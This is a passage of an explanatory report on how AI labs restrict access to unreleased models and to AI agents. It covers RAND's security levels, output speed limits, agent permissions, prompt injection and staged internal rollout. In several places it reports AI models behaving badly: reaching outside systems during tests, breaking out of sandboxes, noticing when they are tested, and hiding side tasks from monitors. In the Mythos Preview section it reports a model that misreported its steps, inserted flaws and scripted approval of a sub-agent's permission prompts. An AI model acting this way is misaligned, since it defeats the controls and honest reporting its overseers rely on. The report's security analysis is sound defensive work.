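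- their clearance is at the level this model requires, and nobody has suspended it
- the project register lists them as a current member of the hospital study
- the question is on the study's approved list or within its allowance for follow-ups
- the request comes from a company laptop with current security updates, through the study's isolated workspace
- the logging service confirms that it is recording
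- the end date of the person's permission has not passed.

In every other case, refuse and record the refusal.

Tomas meets all seven conditions, so the question goes through. The system logs the time, his account, his device, the model and rule versions, and the full text of the question and answer. If he tried again that evening from his own computer, the system would refuse, even though he is the same person working on the same project. When his permission expires, the last condition fails and his access stops without anyone having to cancel it.

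The logging condition would also have helped with Anthropic's contractor problem, where a single flag switched off both the filters and the logs. Under this rule, switching off the logs also shuts off the model. If a lab received another directive like the one of June 2026, it could add a condition on legal status, which would apply immediately to every tool that uses the rule.

### Roles and attributes

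Under role-based access control, the lab gives permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. RAND expects this even at its lowest level of security, with a few predefined roles such as engineering and human resources. Roles are easy to audit because anyone can read a list of what a safety evaluator may do and a list of who the safety evaluators are.

But a role can't easily limit a tester to one model, for one project, until a certain date. A lab with 5 roles, 20 projects and 3 levels of clearance would need up to 300 roles to cover every combination. Attribute-based access control avoids this by deciding each request from current facts about the person, the model, the device and the action, as the system did for Tomas.

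The decision is reliable only if those facts are. If the project register is out of date, Tomas may keep access he no longer needs. Anyone who can edit the register can also grant access, perhaps without realising it, so the lab has to protect the register almost as carefully as the model. Auditing is also harder, because an auditor has to run the rule for every employee to find out who can use the model. A sensible lab would probably combine the two methods, using roles to set the maximum access for each job and attributes to narrow it.

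### What the logs are for

The rule can't catch someone who misuses access they are entitled to. An engineer with standing permission to use an unreleased model meets every condition, whether they are fixing a bug or looking for flaws in a bank's software. Login records would look the same in both cases. Only a record of the engineer's prompts and the model's responses would show the difference.

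A log is useful only if the people whose actions it records can't alter it. RAND recommends logs that accept new entries but can't be edited. To protect against state-backed attackers, it recommends sending the entries over a one-way hardware link to a separate network. It also advises labs to look for patterns across all of a person's sessions, because someone might ask one harmless-looking question a day. Labs should also check for patterns across all users, because an attacker might use many accounts. A lab can also plant decoys, such as a fake weight file that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective.

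Full logs are dangerous to keep. The log of a helpful-only model may contain weapon instructions the lab is trying to restrict, and an agent's log may contain passwords. Reading the logs should therefore require a separate permission, with its own vetting and log.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how strong these controls should be use the scale RAND published in 2024, after interviewing about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. For each level, RAND describes the attackers a system can probably stop and lists measures that would roughly achieve this. It offers the lists as benchmarks, not as a standard a company can pass.

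| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups can reach the weights; a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people; two approvals for sensitive code; no permanent access |
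| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a waiting period for code changes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated storage; nobody works on the system alone |

SL2 does not cover the threat from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore be fairly safe from ordinary hackers but still have a model that any of its engineers could steal.

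At SL3, even authorised people can no longer simply read the weight files. Most work goes through functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns text. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, on a server that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights freely, but only on an isolated network in a room that no storage device can enter or leave. At most 20 may make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

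These numbers are judgements, and the experts disagreed about them. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce the conflict, because a researcher who can do an experiment through a reviewed function doesn't need to be one of the 50 people with access. This is fairly convincing for routine work, but less so for debugging and for research into how models work internally, where RAND concedes that popular tools give the user full access to the weights.

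Besides limits on access, RAND recommends background checks for all employees. Those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems would also undergo extensive screening every six months, about twice as often as the SL5 draft standard would rescreen its custodians. RAND also recommends giving staff an easy way to report worries about a colleague. It cites a US Defense Department study of people convicted of taking data from their employers, which found that in almost 40% of cases others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. To find out how much one dishonest employee could take, RAND recommends giving outside testers real employee credentials.

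### Two people, approved code and isolated networks

The two-person rule forces a thief to recruit or deceive a second person. At SL3, RAND applies it to changes in sensitive code and warns labs to remove any way around it, such as a button that forces a change through. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software that handles the weights and approving it. Without the wait, an attacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

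The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues suggests enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that give access to protected models. The rule works badly when the second person approves everything out of habit or friendship. The US government's security catalogue recommends rotating the pairs to guard against collusion, and this should also make approval out of habit or friendship less likely.

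Requiring a second person also does little if neither person can tell what a program does. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight, which looks harmless but can be used to copy the whole model if someone runs it enough times. In the SL5 draft, code can run next to the weights only if the lab has tested and digitally signed it, and the chips don't run unsigned code. Researchers can't open an interactive session there to try things out. An attacker could still combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips don't prevent this.

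The draft puts the weights in what it calls weight enclaves. These are small networks that contain only the machines that need direct access to a protected model, such as those that train or run it. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no connection to the internet. Researchers work in the larger network and send requests to the model through a controlled link. Experiments that an AI system designs also run in the larger network, in confined environments, so untested code stays away from the weights.

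Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff have to carry large files between them on encrypted drives. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, as Thiergart and colleagues recognise. Training data also has to come in from outside, and it could contain material designed to corrupt the model. New data would wait in a separate staging area until software had screened it, and people would review what the software flagged. Even the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, according to the draft.

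Weights are normally encrypted in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them during this step by decrypting them only inside a sealed part of the chip, which first proves that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step. Two years later it was still unfinished, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim that confidential computing withstands physical attacks.

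### Slowing a thief down

If all of these controls fail, a lab can still limit the speed of the connection out of the enclave so that stealing the weights would take too long. Answers can get through because they are much smaller than the weight files. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. They let each lab choose the speed.

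If the weights fill 1 terabyte, copying them at 1 megabyte per second takes about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes about 3 years.

A thief who needed twelve days to take the whole file could have finished within the roughly two weeks that a flaw let contractors query Mythos Preview without its biological filters. If the theft took three years, the model would probably be obsolete by the end, and the lab would have had many chances to notice.

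But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a model often works well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. It advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file. The table includes that case and a much stricter limit that RAND uses as an example.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
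|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3 years | 4 months |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

With RAND's safety margin, the three-year limit shrinks to four months, which a patient intelligence service could easily wait.

The time needed to steal a large file depends on the number of accounts as well as the output limit on each. RAND suggests that a lab could allow each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, for up to 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to take a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months to take a tenth of it.

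A speed limit does not protect a short secret. A 20-kilobyte description of a new training method would take two seconds to leave at 10 kilobytes per second, and three minutes under RAND's strict example. The limit also does not stop someone from stealing a drive, finding a less protected copy of the weights or using the model inside the lab to cause harm. Even at 10 kilobytes per second, more than 100 million words of the model's answers could leave each day, and a competitor could use them to train an imitation.

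The limit also restricts legitimate work. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so the whole lab would get fewer than two such answers a second. That might be enough for people, but not for thousands of AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or having the model send out only a plan for weaker models outside to carry out. Their approach fails if future models become small, or if useful outputs become nearly as large as the models. RAND's experts argued heatedly over speed limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

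When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, but it did not publish the maximum speed. It also announced that access to the weights would require approval from two people.

### Emergencies, administrators and contractors

Strict rules can lock out the people who need to fix a problem. If the project register crashes, the system may refuse every request, including those from the engineers trying to repair it. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal checks. Because this account is an obvious target for thieves, a lab can make it safer by requiring two people to open it, alerting the security team as soon as it is opened, closing it after an hour or so, and reviewing all its activity the next day.

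The two-person requirement should apply only to granting access. One person should be able to shut a model down or suspend an account, because waiting for a colleague could let damage spread, while the only harm from a mistaken shutdown is some lost work.

At SL5, RAND would allow no emergency route to the weights. If the lab loses the key, nobody can recover the data, and staff may not break the security rules even to restore a failed system. This closes off a route that attackers often use, but the lab could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. To guard against that loss, it would have to keep a second copy under a separate key, which gives a thief another target.

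Administrators are a harder problem because they run the system that enforces the rules. Someone who can edit Tomas's rule can delete the condition about projects, and someone who can edit the personnel records can give themselves a clearance. They effectively have every permission the system controls, even if they aren't on any list of people with access to the model. RAND's cap of 20 people who can copy the weights does little to limit access if another 30 can add themselves to the list.

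Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, was both a contractor and a system administrator. The agency's director told Congress afterwards that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. A lab should adopt the same rule and make sure that whoever manages accounts can't also alter the logs. RAND treats any code or setting that affects security as sensitive, so changing an access rule needs the same approvals as accessing the weights.

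Limits are harder to enforce for contractors because the lab may depend on a vendor to report that a worker has left or that a laptop is secure. If the vendor is slow or careless, the system applies its rules to false information. The risk is greater when the contractor's software connects with an API key, because the system then checks only the key, not the person using it. A key that expires within hours and works only from one approved machine is much less useful to a thief.

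A contractor's mistake can also give a model access to outside systems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Choosing carefully who could start such a test would not have fixed the environment.

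From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends giving no outside service access to the weights, and it recommends that suppliers that could reach other sensitive material be as secure as the lab itself. Even isolated systems need secure suppliers. RAND cites reports that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, got into the facilities through hacked suppliers.

### What labs have promised

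The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the most detailed commitments on enforcement (GPAI means general-purpose AI). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules would start on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

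The text of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu asks signatories to

- keep a register of every device and place where they store unreleased weights
- authorise only the people and software that need access to the weights, and check the list at least every six months
- protect the connections to the weights, for example by limiting the speed of output
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights without such protections
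- run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights or to the systems that control it.

The last item covers administrators, whom a narrower rule could have missed. But the code sets no maximum number of people and no speed, and it calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate". A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. Each signatory also chooses which attackers it intends to stop, as long as it considers outsiders, insiders and what its models can do. Two companies could therefore both comply while providing very different levels of protection.

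It is also hard to find out which of RAND's levels a lab has reached. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends protection at roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but it does not show that the company has achieved this. No leading lab appears to have publicly claimed a particular level for all its systems. The assessments that Mehta reported put OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, which fits Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders.

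METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, suggests how large the gap may be. The developer would have to reach SL3 before building a model that could succeed half the time on hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. GPT-6 Astra very probably meets that threshold, given its hacking ability. The developer would also have to retest a model before giving new teams access to it. METR does not present the template as best practice, and no lab has to follow it.

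Regulators may know more than the public about a company's security. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires signatories to report to the EU's AI Office, with almost no redactions, how closely their security matches guidance such as RAND's. But a company owes this report when it puts a model on the market, so a model it keeps for its own staff would not require one, even if it were the company's most capable.

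## AI agents as holders of access

AI agents at a lab now open files, run code and start experiments, as employees do. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code. Agents now do much of this work without a person approving each step, so an access tier has to specify what an agent may do as well as what the person who started it may do.

### A separate identity for each agent

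The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's account. The agent can then do everything the user can, and the logs don't show which of the two acted. If the agent malfunctions, suspending the account also locks out the user.

Security researchers propose treating each agent as a principal, meaning an entity whose authority a system can define, limit and audit separately. Gekker and colleagues want agents to have short-lived identities with permissions for a single task, instead of inheriting all of their user's permissions. The experts they consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third among AI security priorities, one place above confidential computing.

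A lab would register an agent before giving it any access. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, the record should include the agent's owner, purpose, model, permitted tools and memory. It should also state whether the agent may create other agents and which actions need a person's approval. If an agent that reads calendars later gets access to email, the lab should approve the agent again.

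Surapani and colleagues also separate proof of identity from permission to act. The agent first proves which program it is, but this alone gives it no access. It gets a short-lived credential for a particular action only after the system has checked the user, the task and the rules.

Some agents have no user when they act. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that work on a person's behalf from agents triggered by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. An agent of the second kind, such as one that checks every training run for faults overnight, needs its own narrow permissions and an owner who answers for it. Microsoft (2026) warns that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent is acting as itself, as its user or as a mixture of both, which leaves accountability unclear.

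Registration has to be quick, or staff will run unregistered agents. Most of these proposals are also for businesses in general, not AI labs. Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems that let people reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and challenge them afterwards. OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents, but no leading lab appears to have published the permissions it gives such agents.

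### The overlap rule

Once agents have their own identities, a lab can apply a simple rule. An agent may do something only if its user, the agent itself and the task all allow it. In mathematical notation, the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of three sets:

permissions = user ∩ agent ∩ task

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a working demonstration that combines the first two sets, so an agent can reduce its user's access but never expand it. The ATH Protocol, a scheme for giving agents access to online services, uses all three sets and issues no credential if they have nothing in common. But the agent itself requests the permissions for each task. A lab would do better to have the person who approves the task choose the permissions, because a faulty agent may request too many.

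Suppose Tomas, the fictional tester, has an agent that works overnight on his hospital study. The lab uses the same kind of agent for several teams.

| Action | Tomas | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the approved questions to the helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Save the answers in the study's folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another team's virology results for comparison | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
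| Email a summary to the hospitals | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Fine-tune a model | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Tomas may fine-tune a model for another project, but his agent can't do so as part of this one. If the lab suspends Tomas, the agent loses all its access for the study, because Tomas then has no permissions himself.

The rule also works when one agent gives work to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits each agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain above it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. If Tomas's agent starts a second agent to grade the answers, the second agent needs permission to read the study's folder but not to query the model.

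The task's permissions are the hardest of the three sets to define. Tomas might describe his task as "compare how the two models answer", and software can't reliably turn that into a list of permissions. Surapani and colleagues note that a widely used standard for access credentials lets a program request permission to read files, but the usual request doesn't include the purpose, who may receive the contents or when the task ends.

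Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent that can read hardware orders, job schedules and staff messages might work out when the next big training run will start, even if the date appears in none of them. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

A strict overlap would also disable some useful agents. For example, an agent that checks employees' questions against a confidential list of dangerous pathogen research has to read a list that its users must not see. The lab could run the agent as a separate service that returns only "yes" or "no", though someone who sent enough questions could reconstruct part of the list.

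### Borrowing an agent's access

A less trusted user can get around an access tier by having a more trusted agent act for them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a name Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells Hardy's example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected directory so it could record usage statistics. A user who had no permission to change a billing file in that directory told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

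At a lab, the deputy could be an engineering agent that has access to an unreleased model and takes requests in a company-wide chat channel. A salesperson who may not use the model asks the agent for the model's answer to a customer's question. If the agent acts on its own permissions, the salesperson gets the answer, perhaps without realising that anything is wrong. The overlap rule would block the request because the salesperson's permissions count too.

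This works only if the system can identify who made the request, and that information can be lost in a long chain of agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a main agent that passes part of a task to a second agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person. The tool accepts the credential because it is valid. To prevent this, every request has to include the whole chain, and the tool has to check it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent without a permission might set up and launch another agent that has it. A new agent's permissions should therefore never exceed those of its creator.

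The less trusted party may be an outsider without an account who hides instructions in the web pages, emails or documents an agent reads. This attack is known as prompt injection. The overlap rule can't detect it, because the agent's user is genuine, but it limits the damage. An agent with permission only to summarise invoices can't make a payment, no matter what an invoice contains, though it could still write a false summary.

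Telling the model to ignore such instructions helps, but Surapani and colleagues argue that this can't be the main defence, because a model isn't certain to follow its instructions. A separate program has to check each action before it takes effect.

### No reading up, no writing down

An agent can also leak restricted material by writing it where people in lower tiers can see it. Okta, which sells identity software, gives the example of a finance chief's agent that reveals executives' pay in a chat channel that includes junior analysts. The overlap rule doesn't prevent this, because the finance chief and the agent are both allowed to read the figures and post in the channel. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that permission to read a document doesn't have to include permission to transmit it.

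Okta's solution is to check what every recipient may see before the agent retrieves anything. If the recipients are the 40 people who can open a folder, the agent could retrieve only what all 40 may see.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a stricter approach in 1973 for US Air Force computers that held secrets at several levels. Their rules give a level to every file and every running program:

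- **No reading up:** a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
- **No writing down:** a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

Suppose a lab puts company-wide material at level 1, work on unreleased models at level 2, and answers from helpful-only models at level 3. An agent at level 3 can read everything but can write only to level 3. An agent at level 1 can't read answers from helpful-only models.

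Together, the rules prevent leaks through any number of agents. If an agent reads file X and writes to file Y, then X's level is no higher than the agent's, and the agent's is no higher than Y's, so X's level is no higher than Y's. The same holds at every later step, so the contents of X never reach a lower level as long as nobody changes the levels.

The second rule suits agents because it was meant to guard against programs more than people. The military trusted a cleared officer not to talk, but the officer might unknowingly run software that secretly copied files. A lab faces a similar risk with an agent that may have read an outsider's instructions.

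The same rule would block a lot of ordinary research. An evaluator's agent could not send the product team the score of a helpful-only model, and an agent that had read restricted training logs could not report a bug to the engineers who maintain the shared code. Even a web search would break the rule, because the search terms leave the lab. Under a strict version of the rules, the Claude agent that checked Anthropic's August 2026 risk report against internal records could not have sent its corrections to anyone at a lower level.

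Levels also tend to rise. If an agent reads one level 3 file on Monday and keeps working, everything it writes that week belongs at level 3, and colleagues need level 3 access to read its routine notes. The lab can start a fresh copy of the agent at level 1, without the old notes, as long as nobody has trained the model on the restricted material. It doesn't have this option with people, who can't forget what they have read.

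A lab could also have people review material and lower its level. But if 200 agents each write ten reports a day and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 100 hours a day. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who approve so many requests get tired and start approving everything. Letting a few fixed formats through automatically would take less work. For example, a whole-number score from 0 to 400 contains less than nine bits of information, far too little to hide a weapon recipe in.

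The Bell-LaPadula rules protect the secrecy of material but not its quality. They let a level 3 agent read a malicious web page and a level 1 agent write false data into a level 3 folder. Ken Biba proposed the reverse rules in 1977 to keep unreliable material out of trusted files. If a lab applied both sets of rules with the same levels, agents could exchange material only within their own level. It seems more practical to apply the Bell-LaPadula rules strictly to a few stores, such as weights, training methods and answers from helpful-only models, and to check recipients everywhere else.

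### Whether an AI system can have a clearance

An agent that needs restricted material for its task may still be unsafe to trust with it, which raises the question of whether a lab could vet agents too. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, extend the idea of an insider from people to AI systems. They suggest counterparts to many of the checks employers make on people, but accept that none is an exact match. The last column of the table adds some difficulties a lab would face.

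| Check on a person | Counterpart for an AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Work history | Model card describing the system's purpose and test results | The lab that wants to use the model usually writes it |
| Criminal record | Record of past wrongdoing, kept by a public body | A new model has no past |
| Nationality and education | Where and how developers built the system | Much the same for all of a lab's own models |
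| Known associates | Training data | Far too much for people to read |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of the model's "personality" | Results so far are patchy |
| Monitoring at work | Automatic detection of unusual behaviour | An agent's normal behaviour changes with every task |

In one way, vetting an AI system is easier than vetting a person, because a lab can run thousands of tests quickly. The lab can also measure how well its tests work by deliberately training models to misbehave and counting how many the tests detect, which it can't do with its screening of employees. But the result may not apply to a model that became misaligned by accident.

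#### Where the comparison fails

A clearance covers one person, whereas a lab tests a model once and may then run thousands of copies. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000, and the lab's agents complete a million tasks a day. The lab would have about ten serious incidents a day, even though the model would have looked safe in almost any test.

Copies also weaken the two-person rule. If two people each miss one bad change in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in 100. Two copies of the same model may miss the same changes, so together they could still miss one in ten. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different companies check each other, which should help somewhat. But Gekker and colleagues point out that models trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots. They prefer human review, limits built into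 hardware, or mathematical proof that a system has certain security properties.

Vetting people also relies partly on what they have to lose. An employee who steals weights risks losing their career and going to prison. An AI system faces neither penalty, and Martin and Mercer note that there is no agreement on who should be accountable for what it does. They suggest deterring the outsiders who might try to manipulate it. A lab could also hold the agent's registered owner responsible, which would at least give one person a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

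The biggest difficulty may be that a model can behave differently when it is being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's November 2026 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

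Job applicants also behave well in interviews, but an employer can ask people who knew them years earlier. A lab's closest equivalent is to start a new model on low-risk work and study the logs before giving it more access. The low sandbox figure also doesn't measure the rate in ordinary work, where the opportunities are different.

A clearance for an AI system therefore seems useful mainly as an upper limit on what a given model may access with given instructions and tools. Having a clearance is a poor reason to relax the technical limits on an agent, because passing the tests is weaker evidence about a model than a long, clean record is about a person.

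#### Review and withdrawal

A model's clearance would need continuing review, as a person's does. Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead a lab to reconsider an agent's access, including a new model or prompt, a leaked credential, corrupted memory and an unusual pattern of requests. New evidence about a model can also justify a review, even if the agent has not changed. If a lab raises its estimate of the risk from misalignment, as Anthropic did in August 2026, it should review every agent that uses the affected models.

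Withdrawing access from an agent takes more than cancelling its credentials. If it has started other agents, they may keep running after it stops, so the lab must be able to find and stop them too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends interrupting agents mid-task when permissions change, because a check at the start of the task would miss the change. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may still have saved copies of material it can no longer open. Surapani and colleagues would let a lab suspend an agent during an investigation or retire it permanently, keeping its records in either case.

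If the problem is in the model, the lab has to suspend every agent that runs on it, much as OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra. A lab whose agents all use the same model could lose most of its automated work at once, so it needs an older model ready to take over the essential tasks.

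## Limits on purpose and timing

A lab can approve a person or an agent to use a new model and still restrict what they use it for and when they may start. For example, Anthropic's terms allowed outside partners to use Claude Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Its own staff had far more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), they used the model for research, model training and security, often as an autonomous agent. But the model was not permitted to manage access controls, a power it could have used to lift other limits on itself.

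Timing matters because a lab knows least about a model when it is new, which is also when staff are keenest to try it.

### Opening a model in stages

A lab can open a new model to a few testers first, then to its safety and security teams, and then to the rest of the staff who need it. Between stages, someone decides whether to continue. The table shows how a fictional lab might do this.

| Stage | Who may use the model | For what | Check before the next stage |
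|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 testers | Tests in isolated workspaces, without company credentials | No sign of sabotage or of attempts to steal weights |
| 2 | Safety and security teams | Longer tests; finding flaws in the lab's own software | Monitoring reliably catches the bad behaviour found so far |
| 3 | General staff with a need | Ordinary coding and analysis | No serious incident in two weeks of heavy use |
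| 4 | Researchers building the next model | Training code, training data and experiments | Regular review from then on |

Security staff get access early so that they can fix flaws in the lab's systems before hundreds of agents start running there on the new model. The researchers building the next model get access last because a subtle fault in their work could carry over into that model, and withdrawing the new model would not remove it.

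The checks need evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that whenever a lab deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report arguing that the deployment is safe. A lab must also be willing to stop a rollout at an early stage. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a Model 1, similar in ability to Mythos 5, that the company did not expect to deploy widely even among its staff.

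### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to give staff access to a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They could immediately run it in coding tools that let it act without asking permission at each step. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that the company worried it might damage internal systems, so for the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model for 24 hours before opening it to most staff.

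During those 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of agent tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks at the same time. These included

- a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a version altered to be less aware of being tested
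- tests of its ability to get around safeguards
- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how well it could reason without writing anything down for a monitor to read
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in training exercises
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

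The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February 2026.

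The public announcement followed six weeks later, on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that launch partners had access well before then, so the model may not have been purely internal for all of that time.

Anthropic is fairly critical of its own review. The most worrying behaviour came to light only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The team had done too little testing of long tasks, where the company most feared problems, and the deadline had pushed it towards looking for obvious failures. Because the group was small, the model was also tried on fewer kinds of work than it would be in normal use. Any lab that opens access in stages will have this last problem, because restricting use to limit damage also reduces what it can learn.

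Monitoring of later use found several rare behaviours, mostly in early versions. In one case, Anthropic's tools stopped the model from launching a second agent with its permission checks switched off. The model instead launched one with normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent asked for permission. When asked to find flaws in software, early versions occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as existing ones, though only in a test environment.

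Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one answer in 10,000, and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000. If each answer is independent, testers need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once, and about 1.5 million for a one-in-500,000 behaviour. A small group would struggle to produce that many realistic answers in a day.

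Anthropic still thought the review was worth doing and planned to repeat it for future models, with trial runs on earlier versions. It has since held back an unnamed frontier model for longer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company as saying it delayed "full internal deployment" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

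### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's newest limit restricts both purpose and timing. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

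The ban covers only this one purpose. As worded, it leaves staff free to test the model's safety, use it to fix the company's own software, or prepare it for customers, unless another rule prevents them. Capabilities research continues with older models.

The waiting period starts when training ends, which could leave a gap. Anthropic's staff widely used early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still developing it. Unless the waiting period also covers such versions, researchers could use a nearly finished model for weeks before the ban applies. Anthropic presumably also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

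The wait is a small, voluntary version of a rule that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to impose on all frontier AI companies. The legal wait for models with "significantly greater capabilities" would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's reasoning that a waiting period would draw a line between two extremes in how labs use AI to develop AI. At one extreme, labs use AI to filter data and make calculations on their chips more efficient, which they have done for years and Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved.

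Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The effect may be modest. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in force as progress accelerated. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126.

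The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Suppose a new model would let a team work 50% faster. In 14 days with the old model, the team would do what takes just over nine days with the new one, so it would lose less than five days.

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent. Lifland generously assumes that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

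### The separate delay in pretraining

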